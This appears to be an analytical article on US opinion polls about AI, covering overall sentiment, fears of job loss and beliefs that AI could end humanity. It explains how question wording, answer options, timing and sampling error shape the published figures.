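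YouGov's figures rose earlier. YouGov (2025) reported that the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 40 in March 2025, 41 in April and 47 in June. It was 46 per cent in spring 2026. If YouGov's opt-in samples behave like random ones, with a margin of error of about 4 points each, the margin on a change between two polls is about 5.7 points. The 13-point rise to June 2025 is well outside that margin, and the 1-point fall since then is within it.

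Some of the disagreement could come from when each pollster asked. Most of the rise YouGov recorded from April 2025 to spring 2026 had happened by late June 2025. Gallup took its 2025 reading in May and Quinnipiac in April, before most of that rise, so both would record a large change by spring 2026. A pollster who started in late June would record almost none.

Pew's figures don't fit this account well. If opinion of AI improved until early 2025 and then soured, Pew should have found less concern in August 2024 or more by June 2025, but it found neither. The difference may lie in the questions. A person can decide that AI does as much good as harm and still feel more concerned than excited. Pew's question also doesn't measure degrees of concern, so someone who goes from slightly worried to very worried gives the same answer. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

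Whether concern has grown therefore depends on the starting date. Pew found a substantial increase since 2021, but neither Pew nor Gallup found a net increase from 2023 to 2026. Gallup, Quinnipiac and YouGov all found an increase since early 2025.

Most of these polls also predate the events of summer and autumn 2026. Pew finished its latest survey a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and more than two months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Of the four pollsters, only Quinnipiac has a later poll, which found no increase in expected harm to daily life. That is some evidence against a sudden shift in general opinion, although people could have become more afraid of losing control of AI without expecting their daily lives to get worse.

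### The effect of a middle option

In the five probability surveys that Roser compared in November 2026, the lead of negative over positive answers varied enormously, as the last column of this table shows:

| Survey in 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative answers per positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
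| Gallup, May | Harm or good overall | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | not offered | 34% | 1.6 |
| Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | not offered | 42% | 1.4 |

Worried Americans outnumber enthusiasts by almost six to one in Pew's poll, but by less than three to two in the Ipsos poll. In polls that offered a middle option, between 9 and 18 per cent of respondents gave a positive answer, compared with 34 and 42 per cent in the two polls without one. The negative shares differ much less. Roser notes that Pew's ratio has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one now. That comparison is fair because Pew offered the same three answers both times.

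The five questions differ in subject as well as in answer choices, so two more similar YouGov polls give a better idea of how the choices affect results. In a poll for *The Economist* on 6–9 March 2026, YouGov (2026) let people say that AI's effects on society would be equally positive and negative, and 27 per cent did. Another 47 per cent expected negative effects and 16 per cent positive ones. About three weeks later, YouGov offered "neither positive nor negative" instead. Only 17 per cent chose it, while 46 per cent expected negative effects and 31 per cent positive ones, almost double the earlier positive share. Many mildly hopeful people seem to choose "equally positive and negative" when they can. Some of the difference may also come from the second poll's mildest positive answer, "somewhat positive", which is easier to agree with than the first poll's "mostly positive".

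NBC News (2026) found a different pattern when it asked the same 1,000 registered voters two questions around the beginning of March. When asked how they felt about AI, 46 per cent were negative, 27 per cent neutral and 26 per cent positive. AI's net rating of −20 points fell between those of the immigration enforcement agency ICE (−18) and the Democratic Party (−22). When asked whether AI's risks outweighed its benefits, with no middle option, 57 per cent chose the risks and 34 per cent the benefits. The negative share was 11 points higher than on the first question and the positive share 8 points higher, so the ratio between them hardly changed. A middle option therefore doesn't always draw more from the optimists than from the pessimists.

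At least one poll found more positive than negative views of AI. HarrisX interviewed 2,011 registered voters in July and found that 56 per cent had a favourable view of AI and 36 per cent an unfavourable one (Barrab 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). The lack of a middle option would not be enough to explain this result, since Quinnipiac and Ipsos offered none and still found more pessimists. One result deserves little weight against seven pollsters who found the opposite, but it makes Roser's title, *No matter how you ask*, slightly too strong.

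### Bad for society, less bad for me

Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them personally. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good. They were evenly split on its effect on their own lives, with 50 per cent saying it was good and 49 per cent bad, though more called it extremely bad for them (15 per cent) than extremely good (3 per cent). ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,545 adults, with a margin of error of 2 points. The one-point difference on personal effects is within that margin, but the gap between the answers to the two questions is too wide to be chance.

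Other pollsters also found that people were more negative about AI's effect on society than on their own lives. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about the next 20 years, 40 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 31 per cent expected a negative impact on themselves. Only 16 per cent expected a positive impact on society, and 23 per cent expected one on themselves. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* describes a November 2025 poll in which half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37 per cent called it good for society.

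YouGov's spring 2026 survey suggests why. While 46 per cent expected AI to have negative effects on society, only 28 per cent expected negative effects on their own lives. The positive share was 31 per cent on both questions. Most of the difference went to the neutral answer, which rose from 17 per cent for society to 28 per cent for people's own lives. The survey also found that 61 per cent thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19 per cent thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Many people who worry about society apparently expect AI to make little difference to their own lives, rather than to benefit them.

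Quinnipiac's results are harder to reconcile with this. It asks about people's own day-to-day lives, but in September 34 per cent expected more good than harm, far fewer than the 50 per cent who told Ipsos a few weeks later that AI was good for them. One possible reason is that Quinnipiac asks what AI *will* do, and a person who finds a chatbot useful today can still expect the technology to make daily life worse.

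## Has fear of losing jobs to AI grown?

Americans have become much more likely to expect AI to cut jobs nationwide. Workers' fear for their own jobs hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Most evidence suggests it has risen since, though one poll series has stayed flat. Some pollsters also ask workers about their own industry, and those answers have moved in both directions.

### Jobs in the country

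Pew Research Center asks what AI will do to jobs in the United States "over the next 20 years". The share who answered "fewer jobs" rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. If both surveys had margins of error of about 1.8 points, the rise is nearly three times the margin of error for the change. The share who expected more jobs stayed at 5 per cent. On balance, the increase in those expecting fewer jobs came from people who had expected little difference (down from 14 to 10 per cent) and people who had been unsure (down from 16 to 14 per cent).

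The Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether advancements in AI are likely to decrease or increase "the number of job opportunities for people", or make little difference. This question is looser, with no time frame or mention of the United States. In April 2025, 56 per cent expected a decrease, and in March 2026, 70 per cent did. That 14-point rise is twice Pew's, in about half the time. The share expecting an increase fell from 13 to 7 per cent.

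Polls that ask about a longer period haven't found more people predicting job losses, even though AI would have longer to improve. Gallup found that 79 per cent expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, while Pew found 71 per cent for the next 20 and YouGov found 64 per cent in spring 2026 with no time limit. One reason is that Pew and YouGov let people answer "not sure", which 14 and 18 per cent did. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting fewer jobs was about 83 per cent for Pew, 78 for YouGov and 74 for Quinnipiac, where only 5 per cent had no answer.

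In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that a majority expected fewer US jobs, as it had over the previous year. Big majorities also thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI partly to replace human workers. Younger people were less likely than older people to expect job losses in that poll. In a Pew survey a month later, however, 73 per cent of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64, while the over-65s were the least pessimistic at 63 per cent. The figure for the under-30s had risen 12 points in two years, more than for any other age group.

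People can expect AI to work well and still expect job losses. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, in which people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs.

### Jobs in one's own industry

YouGov also asks workers whether AI will increase or decrease the number of jobs in their industry. In August 2024, 48 per cent expected a decrease. That share fell to 31 per cent by June 2025, then rose to 41 per cent in spring 2026.

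Only workers answer this question, so the samples are small. In spring 2026, 46 per cent of YouGov's 1,099 respondents had a full-time or part-time job, which is about 500 people. YouGov's published margin for the whole sample, 3.8 points, is 1.28 times the margin for a simple random sample of that size. Applying the same factor to the workers gives

margin = 1.28 × 1.96 × √(0.25 / 500) ≈ 5.6 points

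and a margin of about 8 points on the change between two such polls. The 17-point fall is far too large to be luck, if an opt-in sample behaves like a random one. The 10-point rise is only a little outside the margin. The 7-point difference between August 2024 and spring 2026 is inside it, so the series gives no firm evidence that workers have become more or less pessimistic about their industries since 2024.

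The fall is hard to explain even if it is statistically sound. YouGov reported at the time that the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for society was rising over much of the same period. Workers' concern about their own jobs did not change, though people who had come to believe that AI would spare their industry should presumably have felt safer at work too. In an opt-in panel, the fall is at least as likely to reflect a difference in who answered as a real but temporary rise in confidence.

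### One's own job

Three pollsters have repeatedly asked workers about their own jobs. YouGov asks how concerned they are about AI "resulting in your losing your job, or having your hours or salary cut". Quinnipiac asks how concerned they are that AI "may make your job obsolete". Gallup's yearly survey on work asks whether they worry about each of six things happening "in the near future", including "that your job will become obsolete because of technology" (Gallup, 2023). Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that Gallup's latest figure for this worry was seven points higher than a year earlier.

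| Pollster | Workers who are | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned about AI costing them their job, hours or pay | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24% | 21% | 30% |
| Saad, for Gallup | Worried that technology will make their job obsolete | 22% | 20% | 27% |

Quinnipiac, Gallup and YouGov each found no more fear of losing jobs to AI in 2025 than in 2023. Quinnipiac and Gallup later found a rise, but YouGov didn't. Timing can't explain why Quinnipiac and YouGov disagree, because Quinnipiac published its latest figure on 30 March 2026 and YouGov began interviewing the next day.

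Sampling error could explain it. YouGov also asked its question twice in 2024 and got 35 and 34 per cent, so its five readings span only two points. With about 500 workers in each poll, chance alone would typically spread five readings over about six points. The margin of error on the change from 2025 to 2026 is between 7 and 8 points, so the polls could just about have missed a real rise of 8 points.

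Quinnipiac's 9-point rise is better supported. Quinnipiac interviewed 867 workers in April 2025 and published a margin of error of 3.3 points for them, which doesn't account for weighting. If weighting widens the margin as much as in Quinnipiac's July 2026 poll, and if the March 2026 poll included about as many workers, the margin on the change is about 6 points. The rise since 2025 exceeds that margin, and the 6-point rise since 2023 about equals it. Gallup interviewed 491 workers in 2023. If it interviewed similar numbers in 2025 and 2026, the margin on its 7-point rise would be between 5 and 7 points, depending on the weighting.

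Gallup asks a separate panel of workers how likely they think it is that new technology, automation or AI will eliminate their job within five years. In February 2026, 18 per cent thought it likely, up from 15 per cent in 2025 (LatestLY, 2026), a rise that Sanders (2026) described as an "uptick in alarm". Only 3 to 4 per cent have called it "very likely" in most waves since 2023 (Makridis, 2026).

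A rise of several points since 2025 is more plausible than no change, because three of these four series went up and the fourth is too imprecise to contradict them. Most workers still don't fear for their jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 48 per cent were "not concerned at all", down from 56 per cent a year earlier.

### Compared with the older fear of automation

People worried about machines taking their jobs long before ChatGPT. Gallup's yearly question covers technology of any kind, so answers from before and after ChatGPT can be compared fairly. According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023), the share of workers worried about this ranged from 13 to 17 per cent between 2017 and 2021. It was 15 per cent in 2021 and almost double that, 27 per cent, in 2026.

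Almost all of the rise between 2021 and 2023 came from workers with a college degree. The share of them who were worried rose from 8 to 20 per cent, while the share among workers without a degree stayed at about 24 per cent. Earlier, the people who worried were mostly those whose work a robot or self-checkout machine might do. Chatbots that write text and code gave office workers a reason to worry too. General nervousness about employment doesn't explain the rise, because none of the five other worries on Gallup's list, including layoffs and lower wages, grew significantly over those two years.

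In 2017, no more than 17 per cent of workers told Gallup that they worried about technology making their job obsolete in the near future. AlbanyCEO's *One in Four US Workers Say Technology Will Eliminate Job* (2017) gives a figure very close to Gallup's 27 per cent in 2026, but it counts workers who expected technology to eliminate their job one day, rather than those who worried that it would happen soon. Comparing it with the 2026 figure would therefore hide the change in fear since 2017. The same problem arises with the YouGov series that Our World in Data charts from January 2021 to January 2026. It asks working adults how worried they are that their work could be automated within their lifetime, which covers the rest of a career for a 25-year-old but perhaps only a year of work for a 64-year-old.

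### Why workers fear less for themselves

In every poll that asks about both, people are much more pessimistic about jobs nationally than about their own. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70 per cent expected fewer job opportunities, and 30 per cent of workers were concerned about their own job. YouGov's figures that spring were 64 per cent for the country, 41 per cent for the worker's industry and 36 per cent for the worker's own job.

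Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, used the term "Workforce Paradox" in 2025 to describe people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs but not to take their own. These beliefs are compatible. If everybody knew that AI would eliminate one job in ten over the next decade, every worker would correctly predict fewer jobs, and nine in ten would correctly expect to keep theirs. A worker who plans to retire in five years can also expect heavy losses over 20 years without worrying about their own job.

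Some of the gap may still come from optimism about oneself, the tendency to think misfortune is more likely to strike other people. That would fit the broader pattern of Americans expecting AI to be worse for society than for them. But workers' answers partly reflect their actual situation. Makridis compared Gallup's panel with a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks a generative AI model can do at least as well as a person. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear losing their jobs, and the difference began to widen in early 2026. In most waves, people who used AI at least several times a week were also more than twice as likely as occasional users to say they were very likely to lose their jobs.

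Exposure to AI doesn't fully explain who fears losing their job. After allowing for other workplace factors, Makridis found that employees who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected at work, were six to seven percentage points less likely to fear displacement. Good managers may reassure people without making their jobs any safer. Nobody can yet say whether workers as a group underestimate their risk, but Gallup follows the same workers over time, so researchers will be able to check by 2031 whether those who felt safe in 2026 were right.

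*News coverage* is another possible explanation. People know their own workplace first-hand but learn about the national labour market largely from the media, where they may read about layoffs at distant companies and predictions by AI executives. Direct experience of AI taking work is rare. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 2 per cent of adults said they had lost a job, hours or pay because AI took over some or all of their work. Six per cent said this had happened to a friend, 4 per cent to an acquaintance, 3 per cent to a relative and 3 per cent to a colleague, and people could choose more than one. Seventy-four per cent said it had happened to nobody they knew and 13 per cent were unsure, which leaves about 13 per cent who knew of any case, including their own.

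So most of the 64 per cent who expected fewer jobs weren't generalising from losses they had seen. This is consistent with news coverage shaping their expectations, but doesn't prove it, because none of these polls measured what news respondents had followed. Some may instead have tried a chatbot, seen it do an hour's work in a minute, and drawn their own conclusion about the next 20 years.

The simplest explanation is that many workers are roughly right to expect job losses to fall mostly on other people, including those who don't yet have a job. An employer who needs fewer staff can stop hiring well before it dismisses anyone. Existing workers would then be fairly safe, while graduates and job seekers would struggle to find work. Pollsters ask only employed people about the risk to their own jobs, so the answers leave this group out. In YouGov's survey, 12 per cent of respondents were unemployed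 and 6 per cent were students, and none of them were asked the question. On Pew's national question, pessimism rose 12 points among adults under 30, as one would expect if the people nearest the start of their careers had noticed this risk.

### What happened to jobs in 2026

The American labour market in 2026 had few layoffs and weak hiring. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, note that new claims for unemployment benefit had stayed below 200,000 a week for a month, which had rarely happened since the 1960s. Yet when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked people in September how likely they would be to find another job within three months of losing theirs, the average answer was 46 per cent, close to the lowest on record.

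Worry about finding work has grown faster than worry about losing it. In a Pew survey that ended on 4 October 2026, 48 per cent of adults were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs, up from 27 per cent in July 2022 and 31 per cent in January 2024. This was the highest figure since Pew began asking. Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may already be weakening confidence, and half of the adults in the same survey were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. But Pew's question about finding work doesn't mention AI, and weak hiring would worry people whatever the cause. More than half of the rise since January 2024 had also happened by September 2024, well before Quinnipiac recorded its jump in expected job losses.

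The best-known attempt to count the missing jobs came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers estimated that if white-collar employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend, there would have been about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There were about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the shortfall to workers not being hired, rather than to layoffs.

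They also looked at job advertisements. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. This is better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million figure because it compares industries that use AI heavily with the rest. Those industries may differ in other ways too.

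The estimated shortfall depends heavily on which trend is extended. *Three Million Missing Jobs* (Levanon, 2026), an earlier estimate by the institute's chief economist, instead extended the steady 2015 to 2019 growth of 1.9 per cent a year and arrived at roughly 3 million missing jobs. Levanon wrote that even a generous reduction would leave 2 million. The institute's November figure is lower still. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same sectors, but both rely on an assumed trend, because nobody knows how many white-collar jobs there would have been without AI.

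Neither estimate separates AI from other causes. The November researchers mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the core white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9 per cent by early 2026. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI later prolonged it. Output in those sectors kept growing as employment fell, which would happen if AI were replacing staff, but also if companies that had hired too many people in 2021 were learning to manage with fewer.

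By contrast, the latest monthly figures, reported by Irwin (2026) in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, show that employers had 214,000 more openings in October than in September. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. The hiring rate, however, stayed at 3.4 per cent. One month of growth in openings can't make up for a shortfall that built up over several years, and neither figure can test a forecast that, in Pew's wording, runs to 2046.

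## How many people think AI could end humanity?

In 2026, American pollsters reported figures ranging from 27 to 73 per cent, mostly because they asked different questions. It is easier to tell whether the number has grown, because YouGov has repeated the same question since April 2023. It asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". People can choose from four degrees of concern or say they are not sure.

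### YouGov's question since 2023

| Survey date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

There was no net rise in the first three years. Concern fell by ten points and then recovered nine of them.

Both the fall in concern and the later rise were probably real, given the sample sizes. The first reading, in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), came from 20,810 adults, and YouGov questioned 1,989 that November. The low of 36 per cent, reported in Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, came from 1,110 adults, and the spring 2026 reading came from 1,099 adult citizens. If weighting widened every margin as much as it did in spring 2026, the fall from April 2023 to late 2024 has a margin of error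 of about 4 points, and the rise from then to spring 2026 has one of about 5.5. These margins are calculated as if YouGov's opt-in samples were random. The one-point difference between the first and last readings is well within its margin, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of five points to a rise of three.

The share of people who are very concerned has barely changed. It was 19 per cent in April 2023 and 18 per cent in both November 2023 and spring 2026. The share who are unsure rose from 13 per cent at the start to 18 per cent in YouGov's latest full results. Among people with an opinion, the share who are concerned was also nearly unchanged, at about 53 per cent in April 2023 and 54 per cent three years later.

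The dip roughly matches the quieter period in the news between the extinction statement of May 2023 and the book and open letter of autumn 2025. It also resembles the fall and recovery in Gallup's series on whether AI does more harm or good. But YouGov's figure was already back at 43 per cent in June 2025, before the book came out, so renewed publicity about extinction risk can't fully explain the recovery.

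YouGov asked again in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and around the time of Jacob Coxon's resignation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the figure for conservatives hardly changed (44 per cent, from 45). If about a quarter of adults are liberals and nobody else changed their mind, the total would have risen roughly five points from 2023, to around 50 per cent. This estimate is rough because moderates may have changed their minds too, but it suggests that the September total was somewhat higher than any earlier one and that concern grew far less than news coverage did.

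*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Asked what effect "high-level machine intelligence" would have on humanity, 12 per cent chose "extremely bad", an answer whose label mentioned possible human extinction, and another 22 per cent chose "on balance bad". Comparing the 12 per cent with YouGov's 46 per cent doesn't show how much fear has grown, because the 2018 survey asked people which outcome they expected, and somebody who expects AI to turn out well can still be concerned that it won't.

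### Why 2026 polls range from 27 to 73 per cent

Five polls from 2026 asked about extinction or something close to it. Public First, a London polling company, conducted one for Politico in the week after Coxon resigned, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives its results. The table summarizes most of the questions, with the pollsters' own words in quotation marks.

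| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | "High risk" | 33% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
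| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September | Adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

Yahoo and YouGov got a figure inside this range, 53 per cent, when they asked how likely AI was to "destroy humanity".

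One person could be in the 73 per cent and outside the 27 per cent without any inconsistency. Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the chance is a little over 10 per cent would tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely and tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. Politico's poll would be harder for them to answer, because it is unclear whether "moderate" or "significant" covers a one-in-ten chance.

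### Where the pollster draws the line

The largest effect that can be measured directly comes from adding answers together. Politico's 63 per cent consists of 17 per cent who called it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent who saw a "significant" risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. A journalist could truthfully report any of three figures from this one question:

- 17 per cent think it almost certain.
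- 37 per cent see at least a significant risk.
- 63 per cent see at least a moderate risk.

ABC News's 33 per cent counts only people who saw a "high risk", so it is best compared with the middle figure, which reduces the gap between the two polls from 30 points to 4. The gap on the concern questions also shrinks when only people who were very concerned are counted. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent includes 35 per cent who were only somewhat concerned, and YouGov's 45 per cent includes 27 per cent who were. Without them, the figures are 38 and 18 per cent. The remaining 20-point gap must have some other cause.

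Headlines tend to use the highest total and describe it in stronger words than the poll question did. Politico's respondents rated the size of a risk, and a person who rates a risk as moderate need not be afraid of it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described these ratings as fear, and Landymore (2026) described them as terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The same article mentions that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

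### Concern and likelihood

The difference between asking about concern and asking about likelihood doesn't seem to explain the rest of the range. In the table, Politico got a higher figure by asking about the size of a risk than YouGov got by asking about concern. Better evidence comes from April 2023, when YouGov asked the same 1,000 people both kinds of question. 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, and 44 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely.

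That result depends on "somewhat likely" being an option. Somebody who puts the chance at one in five may well tick it, even though they would say no if asked whether they expected AI to end humanity. Results from different likelihood questions can therefore vary greatly. YouGov's 44 per cent in 2023, The Argument's 27 per cent and Yahoo's 53 per cent all came from people judging how likely the outcome was, and changes in opinion are only one of several possible explanations for the gaps.

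### "Could", "will" and what counts as the end

YouGov asks whether AI *will* cause the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems *could potentially* threaten human survival. The second claim is much easier to accept. "Could" and "potentially" both weaken it, so a person need only think the threat possible to be concerned about it.

Quinnipiac's question also describes a milder outcome than extinction. Politico's and Yahoo's polls use the phrase "destroy humanity", which is somewhere in between, because some people would use it to describe a collapse that left survivors. Only the questions about extinction and the end of the human race are clearly about everyone dying.

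Majorities were already agreeing with "could" questions in 2023. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a May Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent believed AI could threaten civilisation. A month earlier, 46 per cent had told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race. Politico's 63 per cent in September 2026 looks less like a sudden shift beside the Reuters figure, although the two polls can't be treated as a series because one referred to "civilisation" and the other to "humanity".

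None of these pollsters split a sample to compare the two wordings, so nobody knows how many percentage points the word "could" adds. The wording is the most plausible reason Quinnipiac found twice as many very concerned people as YouGov, but Quinnipiac also used telephone interviewers and ran its poll about six months later.

### No time limit

None of these questions, as the pollsters report them, includes a time frame. A respondent may be thinking of the next five years or the next five centuries, and the answer can depend heavily on the period they have in mind. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about two periods separately. Nine per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 per cent thought it was at least moderately likely to do so within 50 years.

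In YouGov's survey the same month, the time frame made an even bigger difference when the question was about extinction from any cause. Eighteen per cent of people thought the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within the next decade, and 51 per cent thought so for the next thousand years. These answers show that a question about AI with no time frame groups people who expect AI to kill them with people who suspect it will wipe out humanity in the distant future.

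Because the question sets no time limit, the results are also hard to compare with the warnings in the news. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. In Rethink Priorities' survey, fewer than one in ten Americans expected extinction on roughly that timescale. A comparable figure for late 2026 would be useful, but a question without a time limit doesn't provide one.

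### The questions that come before

Earlier questions in a survey can affect how people answer later ones. Just before YouGov first asked about the end of the human race, it asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence. It had also asked about the proposed six-month pause, in a question that quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics objected on social media, YouGov ran a second survey within days. It moved the pause question to the end and dropped the one on intelligence. The new survey began by asking about human extinction in general, listed AI beside eight other possible causes, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, and YouGov did not ask them how concerned they were.

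The share of people who were concerned was again 46 per cent. This is good evidence that the first result did not depend on the two leading questions, but it isn't conclusive, because YouGov changed so much at once. Removing the mention of profound risks may have lowered concern, while opening the survey with the end of humanity may have raised it by a similar amount.

The second survey also included an experiment, but on support for a pause rather than on extinction. YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. Support was 57 per cent with no arguments mentioned, 61 per cent with the letter's warning and 60 per cent with the warning and a reply from critics. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with only about 330 people per version, the margin on a difference between two versions is at least 7 points, so the experiment could only have detected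 a large effect. In the first survey, a few days earlier, 69 per cent had supported a pause on the version that mentioned only the warning, compared with 61 per cent for the same wording in the second. That difference must have come from the order of the questions, the sample or the news in between.

In spring 2026 YouGov again asked about extinction alongside other AI dangers. Its published results list the extinction question last, after questions on deepfakes, surveillance, harmful weapons, chatbots that encourage self-harm and AI decisions about deadly force. If people answered in that order, the earlier questions may have made some of the 45 per cent more worried. The order probably wasn't the same in every earlier survey, so it could account for a few points of movement in the series.

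ABC News asked about extinction in a list of possible harms, which may have reduced the share of people who rated it a high risk. That share was 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent for AI eliminating many jobs, 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54 per cent for economic inequality and 33 per cent for extinction. Somebody who has just rated hacking a high risk may feel that extinction deserves a lower rating by comparison, but a poll that asked only about extinction would not offer that comparison.

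### Before and after September

The polls' dates don't explain the range well. The two highest figures come from September 2026, when warnings of extinction were widely reported. But the October poll by ABC News has the second-lowest figure, and about four weeks is a short time for the share of worried people to halve. The polls also differ so much in their wording and in how they count answers that comparing them by date can't isolate any effect of the news.

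Landymore writes that the public is "buying" what AI leaders say, and Politico's poll offers some support for this. About half of respondents thought the leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. But respondents could think the leaders were sincere without being persuaded by them. Politico had no earlier results for its question, so the poll can't show whether any of the 63 per cent had changed their minds that week.

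### What does "very concerned" mean?

A more basic criticism of YouGov's question is that people can interpret "how concerned are you about the possibility" in two ways. Some may take it to mean how worried they are, given how probable they think the outcome is, and others may take it to mean how bad the outcome would be if it happened. The second group can say they are very concerned even if they think the outcome is unlikely.

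A simple formula makes the ambiguity clearer. In decision theory, the expected loss from a risk is

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

Two people who both think AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction can reasonably give opposite answers when asked how concerned they are. One might be very concerned because, with a world population of about 8 billion, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives. The other might be "not very concerned" because there is a 99 per cent chance that it won't happen. We can therefore learn little from the percentage of people who are concerned about how likely the public thinks extinction is.

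YouGov's 2023 survey shows that people can think a cause of extinction likely without being concerned about it. Sixty-two per cent thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 per cent were concerned about it. Many believers presumably think that God's decisions are just, or that worrying won't change them. The figures for AI were nearly identical, at 46 and 44 per cent, but they don't prove that people treated concern and likelihood as the same thing, because the people who were concerned may not be the ones who thought extinction likely.

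The objection is strong against anyone who quotes 45 per cent as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone. It is weaker when the question is used to track opinion over time. Extinction was as bad in 2026 as in 2023, so if concern rises, the cause must be something other than the size of the loss. People may now think extinction is more likely, or they may be thinking about it more often because it is in the news. A question about likelihood, asked on the same dates, could separate these explanations, but YouGov's series doesn't include one.

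### AI among other ways to end the world

People who say they are worried about AI ending humanity often worry about several other things ending it too. In April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes. The table shows the six for which it reported both concern and likelihood.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
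| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| An act of God | 42% | 62% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Pandemics (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent) also caused more concern than AI, and asteroids (37 per cent) caused less. AI ranked fifth of the nine by concern but lower by likelihood, just ahead of infertility and aliens.

A quarter of Americans say that an alien invasion is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, which suggests that people answer such questions loosely. A similar percentage for AI is therefore weak evidence of a considered belief about AI. One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine causes. Some of them may be anxious people, and others may have ticked the same answer for every item.

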